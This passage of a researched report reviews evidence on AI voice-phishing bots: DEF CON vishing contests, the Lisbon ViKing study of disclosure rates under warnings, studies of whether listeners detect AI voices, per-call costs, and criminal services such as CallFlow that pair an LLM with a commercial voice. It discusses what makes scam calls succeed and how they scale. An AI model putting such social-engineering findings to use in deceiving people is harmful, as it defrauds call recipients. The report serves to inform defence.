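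Both accounts can be right, since DirectDefense timed its own entry and Wintermeyer was describing the whole field. He too mentions a bot that got someone to open a web address, quite possibly on the same call, and he was impressed by the method's potential. But neither account gives the number of objectives, calls or hang-ups, so we can't tell from them whether the bots had improved since 2024.

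The Social Engineering Community, which runs the village, listed the contest again for August 2026, but no results appear to be public. The village's human callers still did well that year. CovertSwarm's *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34 and Black Hat* (2026) reports that urgency and a human touch consistently beat elaborate scripts in live vishing challenges. CovertSwarm had a team in the human competition and sells human-led security testing, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

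### Callers who claimed to be machines

In the main competition in 2025, the judges asked human contestants to pretend to be bots, announce at the start that the call was automated, and then work through the usual questions. According to Wintermeyer, this was very successful. Many people who answered did not object, and some adapted by giving commands such as "Please repeat".

A bot may therefore not need to pass as human to get information from an office worker. Companies have accustomed their staff to automated calls, and a machine that asks about antivirus software may seem no stranger than one that asks for a customer number. If so, Carpenter's claim that nobody had an inkling they were talking to AI matters less than it seems, and the FCC's proposed rule requiring AI callers to identify themselves might make few people more cautious.

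The contestants had an advantage over real bots because they understood every answer and could respond immediately. Wintermeyer also doesn't say how many such calls succeeded.

### How often people comply

Contest reports tend to leave out the people who refused, but Figueiredo, Carvalho and their colleagues counted them when they tested ViKing, the research system they built in Lisbon. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at a fictitious company and gave them a file of public and confidential information about it. ViKing then phoned each of them three times. Two of the calls had harmless purposes, such as delivering a package. In the other, which could come first, second or third, ViKing tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number.

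The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

| What participants were told | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be careful, because phone scammers have attacked the company before | 20 of 60 (33%) |

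Overall, 124 people, or 52 percent, gave the information away. Examples in the instructions seem to have helped most in protecting the chief executive's number, which many people may not think of as secret. The groups were small, but 17 of the 20 people asked for the number in the second group gave it out, compared with 8 of 20 in the third, whose instructions listed direct phone numbers among the examples.

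Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 never flatly refused. They offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to send an email, and the bot hung up. An ordinary office procedure can stop a bot from getting information even if the employee suspects nothing.

The percentages are a poor guide to real offices. The participants had no job to lose and the password was invented, so they were probably more willing to reveal it. But they also knew they were in a study and may have paid closer attention than a busy receptionist would. The decline from group to group is more reliable, because every group was playing the same role. The researchers could not spare people to make hundreds of calls, so they had no human callers to compare with ViKing. Their results can't be used to test Carpenter's claim that bots are "just as effective" as experienced social engineers.

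Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) compared AI voices with human ones in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. The calls covered five kinds of scam and used six AI voice models, with human versions as a baseline. Overall, 16.5 percent said they would or might comply, rising to 36 percent for calls impersonating a relative in distress. Listeners rated some of the AI voices about as highly as the human ones, and occasionally slightly higher.

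This supports Carpenter on how persuasive an AI voice can sound. But participants listened to recordings, so the experiment did not test whether a bot could keep an unpredictable conversation going, which was what most impressed people about Carpenter's bots. In a live call, a bot might misunderstand a question or leave an awkward silence, and the listener could ask for a number to call back. The percentages also include people who were unsure, and people may not act in a panic as they expect to.

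The high figure for the distressed relative suggests that the village's contests, which ban pretexts based on fear, may understate what a bot that used them could achieve.

The best evidence that AI can match human experts at deceiving people comes from email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 101 people. Personalized emails that AI produced without human help got 54 percent to click, the same rate as emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent in a control group. Having a person check the AI's work raised the rate only to 56 percent.

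The software also researched its targets, and 88 percent of its profiles were accurate. Because it did the research as well as the writing, this result bears on Snow's doubt that AI could run a whole campaign unaided, which the 2024 match had left open. However, the software was writing emails, which don't require responses within a second as a phone call does.

### Convincing voices, awkward conversations

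Carpenter's claims about realism cover both whether the voice sounds human and whether the conversation feels like one with a person, which researchers have tested separately.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested the voice alone. They played 22 people the first 10 to 15 seconds of 16 scam calls. Human volunteers read half of the calls, and stock commercial AI voices, not clones of particular people, read the rest. Listeners could answer "human", "AI" or "unsure", and were right 37.5 percent of the time.

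The researchers are too harsh in describing this as worse than guessing. They scored every "unsure" as a mistake, so the usual 50 percent standard for a choice between two answers doesn't apply. Listeners answered "AI" barely more often for AI voices than for human ones, which is a better measure of whether they could tell the two apart. "Human" was the most common answer for six of the eight AI clips, and "AI" was the most common for five of the eight human clips.

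Many listeners took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a real person, but the researchers had scripted the same hesitations for both the human and AI voices. A volunteer reading a scripted "um" may sound less natural than someone speaking freely, which could explain part of the confusion about the human clips. Even so, the usual clues did little to help listeners tell the voices apart. The nine listeners who had taken security awareness training averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

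The much larger voice experiment supports the same conclusion. Its participants identified about 70 percent of the AI voices, but they were suspicious of most voices and recognized fewer than half of the human ones as human. Training employees to hear the difference therefore looks unpromising, while the Lisbon results suggest that telling them what to keep secret can help a good deal.

A live conversation reveals more signs that a caller is AI. After the ViKing calls, the researchers told participants that the callers had been AI and asked when they had first suspected it. About 82 percent said immediately or after a few exchanges. Participants complained of odd speech patterns, a lack of emotion and slow replies. The bot's average delay before replying was at most about 2.1 seconds in three quarters of the calls, and longer in the rest. ViKing also interrupted people. When someone paused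 while spelling out a password, it often treated the first few characters as the whole answer.

One bot mistakenly introduced itself to a participant by the participant's own name, and another said it needed to speak to "insert CEO's name here". Bots were better at improvising, and could invent a surname, job title and email address on the spot, but this could backfire. When a participant asked one bot whether it knew the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call.

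Yet many people who noticed something wrong cooperated anyway. Since 82 percent reported early suspicion and 52 percent disclosed the information, at least a third of participants must have done both. Hindsight may have inflated the suspicion figure, because people like to think they weren't fooled. But the overlap fits what happened when the DEF CON contestants announced they were bots.

Carpenter was therefore right that AI callers can get information from people, but he overemphasized how human they seem. In the ViKing experiment, more natural voices were only modestly associated with more successful attacks. In the larger voice study, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed.

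### What a call costs

Carpenter's subscriptions cost up to $20 a month each, so a person needs little money to get started. The ViKing team calculated that each attempted scam call then cost 38.5 cents on average, 72 percent of which went to the company that supplied the voice.

Because some calls fail, the cost per success is higher than the cost per call. It was about 50 cents with unwarned participants and $1.16, more than twice as much, with those who had received the strongest warning. Neither figure includes the work of building the system and finding people to call. A disclosed password also counted as a success, although a criminal would still have to turn it into money.

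Each call cost cents, but the average attempt lasted 109 seconds, so an hour of talking cost about $12.70. That is well above the American federal minimum wage of $7.25, and further above what many call-center workers earn in poorer countries. The real gap is smaller, because a gang also has to pay human callers while they dial and wait. But at the prices the Lisbon team paid, replacing low-paid callers with ViKing would not obviously have saved money. It would have let a gang add callers in minutes and drop them again, though, without recruiting, housing or supervising anyone.

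Heiding and colleagues reached a result more favorable to the bots by comparing them with callers paid American wages. They estimate that a scammer would lose about $27 an hour using a human caller but make $1 to $3 an hour using the better AI models. They also estimate that developing the system would take about 260 hours of an engineer's time, worth roughly $16,000. At those rates, one bot talking day and night would take between seven months and nearly two years to recover the development cost, while thirty bots, each earning the same, would take one to three weeks.

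Those estimates depend on how many people would actually pay, which a survey can't establish. Using American wages for the comparison also makes AI look better, since scam call centers often operate where labor is cheap. Heiding wrote in an online comment that AI was more cost-efficient in the team's email research than even scammers in lower-income countries. That may not be true of phone calls, because an email needs no synthetic voice, which was by far the largest expense in a ViKing call.

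Voice-phishing bots are becoming easier to build. Carpenter spent months on his, but according to the Financial Times' *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, models that listen and speak directly have replaced the fragile chain of separate tools, and a calling system can now be created in minutes. A profitable scam also needs a good pretext, a list of phone numbers and some way to collect the money, but Carpenter's broad claim that the technology is cheap has held up well.

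### From experiments to criminal gangs

Carpenter's prediction that AI callers could talk to thousands of people at once has much less support. The ViKing team designed its system to run several bots in parallel, but its experiment included only 720 calls in total. Security professionals have gone further in authorized tests. *Vishing At Scale*, a ONE Conference talk abstract, describes the work of a tester who had personally made more than a thousand vishing calls and now uses automated voice agents against large companies and government bodies. The speaker lists persistence and parallel calls among the main changes, but says the comparison is not a controlled study.

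In September 2023 the security firm Group-IB uncovered GXC Team, a Spanish-speaking gang that sold AI voice-calling tools along with fake bank websites. "AI voice calling" can mean anything from a recorded message in a synthetic voice to a bot that converses, so these sales don't by themselves show that gangs had automated the whole call.

A more recent discovery by Group-IB comes much closer. Balonx Sistema is a Mexican criminal service that has rented out fake bank pages since at least October 2025. While investigating a related web domain, Group-IB's analysts found a companion product called CallFlow, which phones people as "Carolina", a bank representative. The analysts learned from leaked code that an LLM writes Carolina's side of the conversation and a commercial voice service speaks it. By default, CallFlow can handle 30 calls at once. Its control panel contained campaigns aimed at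 several banks and a database of phone numbers, and supervisors could listen in on calls.

This is essentially the setup Carpenter demonstrated, adapted for bank fraud and built with products from well-known AI suppliers, including OpenAI and ElevenLabs. It is good evidence that at least one criminal group has tried to link ordinary commercial services in the way he warned about.

The amount of money or information obtained through CallFlow is unknown. Group-IB found that Balonx had collected the credentials and financial details of more than 1,100 people across its entire operation, but the firm doesn't attribute any of these specifically to AI calls. Group-IB, which sells protection against this kind of fraud, also writes that one operator could run hundreds of calls at the same time, far more than the default of 30 lines. It says most victims could not tell Carolina from a human, but reports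 no test of this.

A subscription to the main Balonx service costs 3,000 pesos a week for one person, or about $170 at Group-IB's exchange rate. This is far more than Carpenter paid for his software, but it buys a ready-made criminal business, with fake pages for more than 20 financial institutions. Group-IB gives no separate price for CallFlow.

Police and regulators do not appear to have published figures that separate autonomous bots from human callers who use a cloned voice. The distinction matters for judging scale because a person with a cloned voice can still make only one call at a time. CovertSwarm describes a researcher who cloned a voice in under 30 seconds with free tools and used it to fool a help desk on a live call. That is alarming for any company that verifies employees by voice, but it is little evidence of what automated callers can do.

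Other recent cases suggest that gangs still find people useful. In July 2026 the security company Elastic described another fraud against Mexican bank customers, in which operators wait for a victim to open a banking session, lock the screen behind a fake warning and steer the victim into a live phone conversation. The following month DomainTools, which tracks malicious websites, highlighted a report by the identity-security company Okta on a vishing gang's internal software. The software divided the work into restricted tasks and included project management, which would be of limited use to a gang that had automated its calls.
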